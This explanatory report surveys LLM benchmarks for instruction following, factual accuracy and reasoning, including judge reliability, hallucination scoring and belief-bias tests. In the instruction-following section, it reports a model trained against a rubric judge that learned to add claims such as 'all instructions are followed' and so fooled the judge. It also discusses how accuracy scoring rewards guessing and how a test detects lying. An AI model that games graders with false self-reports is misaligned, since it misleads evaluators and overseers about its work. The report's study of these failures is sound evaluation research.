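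AdvancedIF uses hard accuracy, which means a response counts only if it meets every criterion. OpenAI's o3-mini judges each criterion separately. When the benchmark came out in November 2025, GPT-5 led with 77.9%, followed by Gemini 3 Pro with 74.7%. Both figures average three categories: long lists of instructions in a single message, rules from earlier in the conversation, and rules in the system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user writes anything).

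The categories have different numbers of criteria, which makes their scores hard to compare. The last column below adjusts for this by estimating p, the chance that GPT-5 meets a single criterion, by setting pⁿ equal to its score, where n is the average number of criteria in the category. The estimate is rough because it uses an average and assumes that failures are independent.

| Category | Prompts | Average criteria | GPT-5, all criteria met | Implied rate per criterion |
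|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 402 | 7.44 | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Rules from earlier turns | 736 | 6.08 | 73.9% | 95.1% |
| System prompt | 507 | 9.81 | 72.8% | 96.8% |

By its score, GPT-5 did worst on system prompts. Per criterion, it had more trouble with rules from earlier turns.

AdvancedIF also shows that a high IFEval score is a poor guide to how well a model follows harder instructions. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 89.9% on IFEval but only 51.4% on AdvancedIF. Part of the gap comes from the number of criteria, and part from the experts keeping only prompts on which a model had failed.

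The judge is a weaker part of the method. He and colleagues compared judges with human experts using F1, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 for perfect agreement. On responses with human labels for every criterion, o3-mini scored 0.723 and Llama 4 Maverick, without extra training as a judge, scored 0.515. All-pass scoring magnifies a judge's mistakes because one wrongly rejected criterion fails the whole response. A judge that wrongly rejected 2% of criteria would fail about 13% of perfect responses on a seven-item rubric.

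A response's claims about itself can also mislead judges. When He and colleagues trained a model against a rubric judge, the model began adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to its responses, and the judge wrongly passed them. They trained a better judge and added criteria that penalized such remarks and unfinished responses.

*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) makes the judge's task easier. It has 273 conversations of up to ten turns. In one, a user organizing a children's film festival first rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18. The user later asks for historical films without repeating the rule, and the model still has to apply it. Only 69 of the conversations test rules like this. The others test whether a model takes account of a nut allergy mentioned earlier when it suggests desserts, edits the right version of a document, or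 keeps to an earlier answer when the user contradicts it. The total score therefore only partly measures instruction following.

A judge model that read the whole conversation before grading the final response agreed with experienced human graders only 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when the judge saw only the final response and a yes-or-no question that a human had written for it, such as whether any of the desserts contained nuts. The person who writes the question has already done the hard part by finding the nut allergy in the conversation and seeing that it matters.

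An agreement of 36% is worse than a coin toss. All six models in the main comparison failed more than half of the conversations, so a judge that passed almost everything would agree with the humans about that often. A judge that failed everything would agree with them more than half the time, which is a fairer baseline for the 93%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model when the benchmark was released in January 2025, scored 41.4%. This score is low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations that at least three of the same six models had failed.

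Late-2026 models still fail often when the rules are long. Surge AI, the data company that supplied AdvancedIF's prompts, also makes HANDBOOK.md, a benchmark that tests whether agents follow company policy while using internal tools. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 52.3%, compared with 44% for Grok 4.7 and 36.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. On IFBench in May, earlier Grok and Gemini models were far ahead of earlier Claude models. The comparison is loose because the model versions differ, but it suggests that a model can be good at counting keywords without being equally good at following a policy.

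### What constraint checks miss

In one IFEval prompt, the user asks who built the first artificial ice rink and requests the name, place and year in fewer than 487 words. The sample response credits John Gamgee, in London in 1876. IFEval's program checks only the word count, so a response under the limit would pass even if it gave the wrong name or no name at all.

IFBench also checks whether a response meets an added constraint, not whether its answer is correct. Stanford AIMS Lab's *IFBench* page shows items from the benchmark with one model's responses. One item asks how many non-negative whole-number solutions an equation has, and requires the response to contain quotations nested three levels deep. The model's working included an impossible running total of −1,386 solutions, but it failed the item only because of the quotation marks. On another item, the model chose the right answer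 about night-time air in the countryside but failed because it could not list ten palindromes.

The program can also be wrong about the constraint itself. Another item on the page requires the same triple nesting of quotations in an answer about European heritage. The model's response has at most two levels, but the program marked it correct. It may have counted apostrophes as single quotation marks.

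A useless response can also pass, as "Hello." did on the bridge question. Pyatkin and colleagues give a longer example from a model that had become too focused on constraints. The prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and also required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several unrelated keywords. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold.

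Evaluators can catch some of this with a minimum standard. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred language models, describes a version of IFEval that gives zero to any response that is incoherent, very repetitive or in the wrong language, however many constraints it meets. That rule would catch the flower-shop response but not a fluent answer about Napoleon's ice rink.

For a broader check, Pyatkin and colleagues removed the constraints from the prompts and asked GPT-4.1 to judge how well each response answered what was left. The judge's scores could differ from the program's. Of four existing models they examined, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct showed the strongest tendency to do worse on the task when it met the constraints.

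Rubrics leave a similar gap because they miss false statements that no criterion covers. AdvancedIF avoids the problem by leaving out prompts that also test factual knowledge. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work from Artificial Analysis, instead compares each finished document with the source material. A document that contains a serious fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

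## How is factual truthfulness measured?

A grader marks a statement true or false by comparing it with a reference. For a short question answered from memory, the reference is usually a stored answer. If the user supplies a document, the reference can be that document. A long answer may contain dozens of claims that no answer key covers, so the grader has to find a source for each one. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. Evaluators also have to decide how to score a model that says it doesn't know.

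### Recall from memory

OpenAI's *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short questions on which GPT-4o and Claude both scored below 50%. It became a standard test, but some of its reference answers were wrong and many questions were nearly the same, including 119 that asked when Colombian municipalities were founded. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) cut the set to 1,000 questions.

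| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose sources restrict use by AI companies | 1,855 |
| Balance topics and types of answer | 1,218 |
| Remove questions with conflicting sources | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that leading models all answered correctly | 1,000 |

In a typical question, the model must give the birth date of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim. An LLM judge compares each response with the stored answer and marks the response correct, incorrect or not attempted. A response that lists several possible answers without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model can't raise its score by listing every candidate.

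Numerical answers take more care to grade. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the stored answer is 2,111,578. The original judge failed a response that was 46 visitors off. Haas and colleagues added an acceptable range to such answers, which is 2,006,000 to 2,217,157 for the castle. A response that is 100,000 visitors off now passes, even though the question asks for the exact number. Adding the ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5 to 58.4 with no change to the model.

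Without search, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the finished benchmark in September 2025 with 55.3% of its answers correct, followed by o3 with 51.6% and GPT-5 with 50.9%. With search, scores are nearly perfect, so the benchmark is not very informative about chatbots that look things up. Jackson and colleagues argue that recall still matters for these chatbots, because a model that doesn't recognize an acronym may search for the wrong thing.

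### Faithfulness to a supplied document

Faithfulness to a document coincides with truth when the document is accurate, but the two can differ when it is wrong. Suppose a brochure wrongly says the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1887, and a user asks a model to summarize it using only the brochure. A faithful summary gives 1887, because the brochure doesn't support the true date, 1889.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) combines a test of faithfulness, called Grounding, with tests of recall, web search and answering questions about images. The Grounding prompts contain documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words) on subjects such as finance, medicine and law. The model has to answer a question, summarize the document or rewrite it. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge every response and fail it if it contains even one unsupported claim. The Grounding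 score is the average of the two judges' pass rates.

A model could avoid unsupported claims by giving almost no information. For example, if the request is to explain why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, its answer might be only that the company "faced challenges". The judges therefore also fail responses that don't properly address the request.

The recall and faithfulness scores of 2025 models often diverged:

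| Model | Recall | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 74% |
| o3 | 57% | 36% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31% | 62% |

Gemini 3 Pro recalled far more facts than its predecessor but was somewhat less faithful to documents. Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled about as few facts as Claude Opus 4.5 and was nearly twice as faithful to documents as o3.

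The faithfulness scores are inexact because the judges make errors. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges with human raters on 320 responses. GPT-5 rejected about 27% of the responses that humans had accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 17%. Both also accepted some that humans had rejected. These errors are too small to explain the gap between o3 and the Gemini models, but they could affect closer comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Flash may also favour responses from Gemini models, which is one reason for using two judges.

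### Long answers checked claim by claim

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests longer conversations in which the model must cite a source for each factual claim. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question after each of the first two answers. The benchmark excludes tasks based on a supplied document because they partly measure whether the model obeys the instruction to use only that document.

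Outside programming, the grading works as follows:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims, and the evaluators sample up to five.
2. The judge searches the web for the cited source and retrieves its full text where possible, including PDFs.
3. The judge checks whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim.
4. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination.

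In one detected error, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said that its questions covered "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A judge that checked only whether the paper existed would have missed this.

In these three fields, the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail. For programming, it is the share of responses with at least one fault, such as a call to a function that doesn't exist. The two ways of counting can give very different numbers, just as soft and hard accuracy can.

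Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest average rate, 30.2%, when it could search the web. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. The results for research questions show what search improved:

| Model | Faulty reference | Content not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

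Search mostly fixed faulty references, but the models still often misreported the contents of their sources. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found. Search didn't help in every field; on legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 35.6%.

Models also repeated their earlier mistakes. Depending on the model, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in first answers appeared again later in the conversation. Single-question tests can't detect this.

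The hallucination rate partly measures careless citation, because a true claim fails if its citation doesn't support it. A rate of 30% therefore doesn't mean that 30% of the claims are false. The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with two human annotators on 87.9% of decisions about content, while the annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. That comparison covered only about 120 claims from ten responses, all on research questions. Checking them took the annotators around ten hours, which is why large tests of this kind rely on automated judges.

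### Why accuracy rewards guessing

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Guessing is a sensible strategy on a test that counts only correct answers, because a random date has about one chance in 365 of earning a point, while "I don't know" has none.

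Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and *Humanity's Last Exam*, give no credit for admitting uncertainty. The tenth, WildBench, uses a graded scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination.

On the FACTS recall test, OpenAI's o3 answered 57.0% of questions correctly, slightly more than the 55.7% for its successor, GPT-5. But o3 declined to answer only 1.9% of questions, compared with 13.3% for GPT-5. Subtracting the correct and declined shares from 100% leaves about 41% wrong answers for o3 and 31% for GPT-5. Someone who relied on the answers without checking them would probably prefer GPT-5, despite its lower accuracy.

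SimpleQA Verified tries to allow for this by using an F1 score as its main result. Here F1 is the harmonic mean of two rates: the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and the share of attempted questions that it answers correctly. With c correct answers, n questions and m attempts, the formula simplifies to

F1 = 2c / (n + m)

This penalizes wrong answers only mildly. The counts below are calculated from the rates that Haas and colleagues published for two models in 2025:

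| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 192 | 163 | 645 | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 278 | 691 | 31 | 28.2% |

The two scores are almost equal, though Gemini 2.5 Flash gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Under the formula, a guess raises the expected score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. At an F1 of 28%, a model raises its expected score by guessing even if it is only 15% sure.

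A direct penalty for wrong answers gives the evaluator more control. Kalai and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold t and telling the model what it is. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is more than 0 exactly when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. Answering therefore raises the expected score only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

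| Threshold t | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a wrong answer | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |

A threshold of 0 gives ordinary accuracy, under which every guess is worth making. At 9/10, one wrong answer cancels out nine correct ones.

The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use. A wrong answer in a pub quiz does little harm, but a lawyer who cites a case that doesn't exist may be in serious trouble. Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluators can't match the penalty for wrong answers to every use, and argue that stating it matters more than choosing it perfectly. If the threshold is in the prompt, a model can adjust to it, and the same model could do best at every threshold. Otherwise, the ranking of models will depend on the penalty, with heavier penalties favoring more cautious models.

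They also argue that adding a few specialized hallucination tests will not be enough while most prominent benchmarks still reward guessing. The mathematics shows how a model should behave to maximize its score, but not how much real models guess because developers pursue such scores. GPT-5's results on the FACTS test suggest that a developer will sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy for fewer wrong answers.

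Models may also recognize some gaps in their knowledge better than others. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented ones. The researchers suspect that a real but obscure paper leaves enough of a trace in the training data to encourage a guess, but not enough for the model to get the details right.

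### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience deducts one point for each wrong answer. An automated agent using GPT-5 wrote its original 6,000 questions. The agent also filtered them for difficulty, removed questions that were too similar, and rewrote or removed those that depended on seeing a particular page. For example, it rewrote "What error is thrown in the example of super.prop?" to describe the JavaScript operation that causes the error, and removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that relying on GPT-5 for the wording might favour related models.

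The models answer without search or other tools. The prompt tells them to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues would recommend also stating the penalty for a wrong answer, but the prompt doesn't. A model's score may partly depend on how well it follows the instruction about admitting ignorance.

A grading model then gives each response one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in millions of British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place:

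| Grade | Example response | Symbol for the count |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 | c |
| Partly correct | 25 | p |
| Incorrect | 28.0 | i |
| Not attempted | "I'm not certain of the exact value" | a |

The counts give three measures:

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

index = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The index runs from −100 to 100 and is 0 when a model gives as many wrong answers as correct ones. Partly correct answers and abstentions neither raise nor lower it.

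The hallucination rate leaves out correct answers, so it differs from the share of all questions that a model gets wrong. If two models each give 10 wrong answers to 100 questions, and the first gets 80 right and the second 20, their hallucination rates are 50% and 12.5%. The hallucination rate also can't be compared with the rate in HalluHard, which is a share of claims.

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, and 16% and 26% for Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model. Out of 100 questions, GPT-5 failed to answer 61 correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of those, or about 49, so its index is about 39 − 49 = −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku failed to answer 84 correctly and gave wrong answers to 26% of those, or about 22, so its index is about 16 − 22 = −6.

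| Per 100 questions (calculated from published rates) | Correct | Wrong | Partly correct or abstained | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 12 | −10 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | −6 |

Claude 4.5 Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly but scored higher, because it more often abstained instead of answering incorrectly. Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index of the 36 models in the paper, 4.8, with 36% accuracy and a lower hallucination rate than GPT-5. It also led in law, software engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, while GPT-5.1 led in business and Grok 4 led in health and in science, engineering and mathematics.

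### A model that always abstains

A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would score 0 on the index. Jackson and colleagues point out that this would have put it fourth out of 36, ahead of GPT-5, although it would be useless. They add that no real model came close. The most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

They also suggest that a future version could halve the penalty. A model that answered every question and got half of them right would then score 25 instead of 0, while one that always abstained would still score 0. Halving the penalty would lower the confidence threshold for answering from one half to one third and change the ranking of real models. On the rates above, GPT-5 would rise to about 14 and Claude 4.5 Haiku only to about 5. The two would tie at a penalty of about 0.83, so whether Haiku, the smaller model,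 was more reliable in 2025 depends on the penalty for a wrong answer.

The hallucination rate has the same weakness to a greater degree, since a model that always abstains gets a perfect rate of 0%. In an earlier ranking on the original questions, Artificial Analysis listed the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, 1%. A low rate shows that a model rarely gives wrong answers, but it doesn't measure how much the model knows.

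The Intelligence Index counts the two rates separately, and a model that always abstained would earn 5 of the 15 available points. GPT-5, with its 2025 rates, would earn about 4.9, so weighting the rates separately does not remove the objection.

### Scores in late 2026

The highest scores have risen quickly. Later in November 2025, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that Gemini 3 Pro had taken the lead with an index of 13, and that only four of 40 models scored above zero. Its accuracy was about 53%, 14 points above the previous record, which Grok 4 had shared. These two scores imply that Gemini 3 Pro answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly. It led because it answered more questions correctly, although it was still wrong far more often than Claude 4.5 Haiku.

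In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company says it removed saturated questions and the 600 it had made public, corrected others and added new ones. It also renamed the index the "net score". Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and most models score lower on the new one.

As of December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79% at its maximum effort setting. A model that always abstained would still score 0, which would no longer put it near the top.

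Claude Fable 5.2 answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, which is the difference between its accuracy and its net score. It failed to give a correct answer to 21%, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered wrongly, is about 57%, or between 51% and 63% allowing for rounding. Its high score comes mainly from how often it answers correctly.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%. LFM3-1.7B, another very small model, is third with 8%. The rate covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly, so the two Gemini models gave wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, a third of Claude Fable 5.2's share. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy, so someone who can check the answers might prefer it, while someone who can't might prefer one of the Gemini models.

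### Answers that change from day to day

AA-Omniscience's scores come from asking each question once. That is enough to estimate an average over thousands of questions, but it doesn't show whether a model would give the same answer tomorrow. Suppose one model always gets the same 90% of questions right, and another has a 90% chance of getting any given question right each day. Both have an accuracy of 90%, but the second model has only about a 48% chance of answering a given question correctly seven days in a row, if each day's result is independent.

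In a 2026 test reported in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked several leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its team hand-graded repeated responses to 22 questions, on subjects ranging from simple facts to voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The five criteria were factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency, and civic responsibility, which includes balance on political questions.

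Full Fact found that the chatbots answered many questions reliably, and that none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive ones. In a few cases, though, the chatbots were clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Some presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

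A fixed answer key would not have caught all of these failures. SimpleQA Verified avoids questions whose answers change, because its key would go out of date, but people often ask about things that do change, such as benefits and voting rules. Full Fact can test these questions because people review the answers. Relying on reviewers makes the test much smaller, though, and 22 questions about British public life are too few to give a general error rate.

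### Testing honesty separately

Unlike the MASK benchmark described earlier, none of these benchmarks can distinguish a mistake from a lie. MASK separately checks whether the model's belief is true, and it can detect a lie even when the statement happens to be true. Suppose a model consistently says, when asked neutrally, that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1887, but writes 1889 when a user pressures it to make the tower seem newer. A factual benchmark would mark 1889 as correct, but MASK would count it as a lie because it contradicts what the model appears to believe.

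## How is logical reasoning measured apart from knowledge?

The bridge question is a poor test of reasoning, because a model may remember the gap instead of working it out, or may start from a wrong date. To measure reasoning on its own, evaluators need questions that a model can't answer from memory or get wrong because of a mistaken fact about the world.

### Puzzles with every premise in the prompt

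Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025), in *ZebraLogic*, tested models on 1,000 logic grid puzzles. Each puzzle describes a row of houses and gives clues about who lives in them. One of the smaller puzzles has three houses, whose residents are Arnold, Eric and Peter. One drinks milk, one tea and one water, and their hobbies are cooking, gardening and photography. Reworded slightly, the clues are:

1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
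2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives immediately to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

By clue 4, the milk drinker has a neighbor on the left, so he can't live in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, so Eric, who drinks milk, lives in house 3, and the cook lives in house 2. Arnold can't live in house 1, so he is the cook in house 2, and Peter lives in house 1. Arnold drinks water, which leaves tea for Peter. The photographer can't live in house 1, and Arnold is the cook, so Eric is the photographer.

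| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

Knowing about milk or photography doesn't help solve the puzzle, and guessing doesn't help much because there are so many possible grids. The three names can go in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, and so can the drinks and the hobbies, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 grids. With N houses and M attributes, the number of grids is (N!)^M, where N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N.

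| Houses × attributes | 2 × 2 | 3 × 3 | 4 × 4 | 5 × 5 | 6 × 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible grids | 4 | 216 | 331,776 | about 25 billion | about 140 quadrillion |

Lin and colleagues generate each puzzle from its solution. Their program fills in a grid at random and lists the clues that are true of it. It then deletes clues one by one, as long as a solver confirms that only one solution remains. This produces any number of new puzzles, at any size, with known answers. A model gets credit for a puzzle only if every cell is right.

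The results below are from early 2025. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, while the other two are not.

| Possible grids | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 97.2% | 98.4% | 84.7% | 81.3% |
| 1,000 to 1 million | 92.1% | 95.7% | 28.9% | 22.5% |
| 1 million to 10 billion | 78.0% | 73.5% | 4.0% | 1.5% |
| Over 10 billion | 42.5% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

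The number of grids is only a rough guide to difficulty, because a large puzzle with direct clues such as "the tea drinker lives in house 3" can be easy. Lin and colleagues also ran each puzzle through Z3, a standard solving program, and counted its conflicts, the times it reached a contradiction and had to backtrack. On puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, an earlier version of o1 wrote about 400 tokens of hidden reasoning per conflict. Past 30 conflicts, the amount of reasoning stopped growing.

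Lin and colleagues call the fall in accuracy the "curse of complexity" and suggest that it reflects inherent limits in the models. Their results give some reason to doubt this, since o1 solved 78% of puzzles in a range where Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 4%. Training models to reason at length had already greatly raised the complexity at which accuracy collapses, and figures from early 2025 can't show what that level is for the models of late 2026.

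The score also depends on the number of attempts. GPT-4o solved 31.7% of the puzzles in one try. With 128 tries per puzzle, it found the right grid at least once for 69.1% of them, but picking the grid whose entries were most common across the tries solved only 37.6%.

### Invented words and changed details

Grid puzzles avoid real-world knowledge because their facts, such as where Arnold lives, are invented for the puzzle. Reasoning about real categories is harder to separate from knowledge. Suppose a prompt says that birds usually fly and that Pip is a bird, then adds that Pip is a penguin. A model may withdraw the conclusion that Pip flies because it followed the argument, or because it already knew that penguins don't fly.

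*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) separates reasoning from knowledge by using invented words such as "Kitylu" and "Atool". A program generates conversations in which a general rule supports a conclusion and later messages confirm the conclusion, defeat it or have no bearing on it. After each message, the model answers whether the conclusion holds, with "unknown" as a third option. The program works out the correct answer from the rules given so far. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.1 in its standard mode answered 64.3% of questions correctly in the easier conversations about general rules and 55.1% in the harder ones.

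Nearly all of the nine models were more accurate when new evidence supported their previous answer than when it defeated that answer. Several correctly said that a message weakened the conclusion but kept the conclusion anyway. Invented words prevent a model from relying on beliefs from its training, but it can still keep a conclusion it reached two messages earlier when new evidence counts against it.

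Another approach is to give a model several versions of the same problem. For *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) wrote 40 syllogisms and three variants of each: one in nonsense words, one with the premises swapped, and one with both changes. These changes don't affect the argument's validity, so a model that reasons from form alone should give the same answer for all four versions.

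| Model | Correct answers | Same answer to all four versions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.8% | 89.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.3% | 51.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 75.0% |

Consistency means little without accuracy, because a model that rejected every argument would be perfectly consistent. Llama 3.2 3B was more consistent than the larger Llama 3.1 8B mainly because it called most arguments invalid, accepting only 16.2% of the valid ones.

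Evaluators can also change the numbers in a problem, as with the made-up dates for the bridge and the tower. If the new version is equally hard, a fall in accuracy suggests that the model had memorized the original. But subtracting 1883 from 1889 is easier than subtracting 1867 from 1903, so a model might fail the second problem because of weak arithmetic, even if it hadn't memorized the first.

A model can sometimes guess the answer from a problem's wording, even if it has never seen the problem before. Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, trained simple statistical classifiers to predict the answers to 19 multiple-choice benchmarks, many of them tests of reasoning. The classifiers used only surface features, such as which words and pairs of words appeared in a question, so they could not follow an argument. They still did clearly better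 than chance on several benchmarks. Some language models also did better on the questions the classifiers got right, which suggests that these models use similar cues, though the researchers consider this evidence inconclusive. Running such a classifier takes little compute and can help check any new reasoning test for this problem.

### When truth and validity conflict

The methods so far try to keep knowledge out. A test of belief bias brings it in on purpose and sets it against logic. Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable, or to reject one because its conclusion is not, and psychologists documented it in people long before language models existed. The test needs four kinds of argument:

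| | True conclusion | False conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | All towers are structures. The Eiffel Tower is a tower. So the Eiffel Tower is a structure. | All towers are made of stone. The Eiffel Tower is a tower. So the Eiffel Tower is made of stone. |
| Invalid | Some structures are made of iron. The Eiffel Tower is a structure. So the Eiffel Tower is made of iron. | Some structures are made of stone. The Eiffel Tower is a structure. So the Eiffel Tower is made of stone. |

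In the top left and bottom right cells, a model that judged only the conclusion would give the right verdict on the argument. In the other two it would be wrong. The content effect is the difference in accuracy between the cases where validity and plausibility agree and the cases where they conflict. Bertolazzi and colleagues calculate it separately for valid and invalid arguments and average the two results. Their figures for Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, show how it works:

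| | Answering directly | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, true conclusion | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid, false conclusion | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid, false conclusion | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Invalid, true conclusion | 67.5% | 86.6% |

When the model answered directly, the difference was 39.1 points for valid arguments (100.0 − 60.9) and 30.5 points for invalid ones (98.0 − 67.5), so the content effect, their average, was about 35 points. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, the effect fell below 10 points. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model trained to reason at length, the effect fell from 21 points to less than 2.

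Averaging the two halves matters because some models are biased toward one verdict. A model that called every argument invalid would get all the valid ones wrong and all the invalid ones right, whatever their conclusions, so its content effect would correctly be zero.

Poddar and colleagues instead measure belief bias as pooled accuracy on the cases where logic and belief agree, minus pooled accuracy on the cases where they conflict. Across 14 models, the average gap was 10.8 points. But they count nonsense conclusions as unbelievable, which gives the two groups very different mixes of valid and invalid arguments. Their totals imply that the first group has 18 valid and 64 invalid arguments, and the second has 58 valid and 20 invalid. A model that called every argument invalid, regardless of content, would score 64/82 (78%) on the first group and 20/78 (26%) on the second, so it would appear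 to have a belief bias of 52 points.

This probably explains much of the study's largest gap, 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which rejected most valid arguments. It may also explain the gap of −13.7 points for Gemma 3 27B, which accepted too many arguments. The finding for the best models is more reliable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.6 and GPT-OSS-20B all had gaps under 2 points and got nearly everything right in both groups.

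### The SemEval competition

SemEval, a recurring competition for language software, devoted one of its 2026 tasks to separating logical form from content. One sample argument concludes that every canine is a mammal, from the premises that not all canines are fish and that no fish are mammals. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises, so the correct answer is "invalid". According to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), the English data contain 960 syllogisms, divided evenly among the four combinations of valid or invalid argument and true or false conclusion. This balance matters because only 24 of the 256 classical forms of syllogism are valid. If each form appeared once, a model could score about 91% by always answering "invalid".

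SemEval's content effect is broader than the one Bertolazzi and colleagues use. It averages the accuracy gap between plausible and implausible arguments with the gap between valid and invalid ones, so it also penalizes a preference for one verdict. Two teams published results for a model answering directly and for the same model working with a logic program:

| System | Accuracy | Content effect |
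|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, answering directly | 98.4% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with a program judging validity | 100% | 0 |
| Qwen3 4B, answering directly | 84.2% | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 4B, with a program judging validity | 95.8% | 2.3 |

The Gemini results come from *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues, 2026). In this system, the model replaces each argument's terms with letters, as in "All B are A", and a short program then looks up whether that form is valid. The perfect score shows that the model translates arguments reliably, but it doesn't measure the model's reasoning because the program checks validity.

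*UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) separated translation from reasoning more directly. Qwen3 4B translated the arguments into logical formulas. Accuracy was 95.8% when a theorem prover judged the formulas. When the model judged them itself, accuracy fell to 79.2% and the content effect rose to 20.2. One likely reason is that the formulas still contained words from the original argument, such as "electronicdevice(x)", so the model could see what the argument was about.

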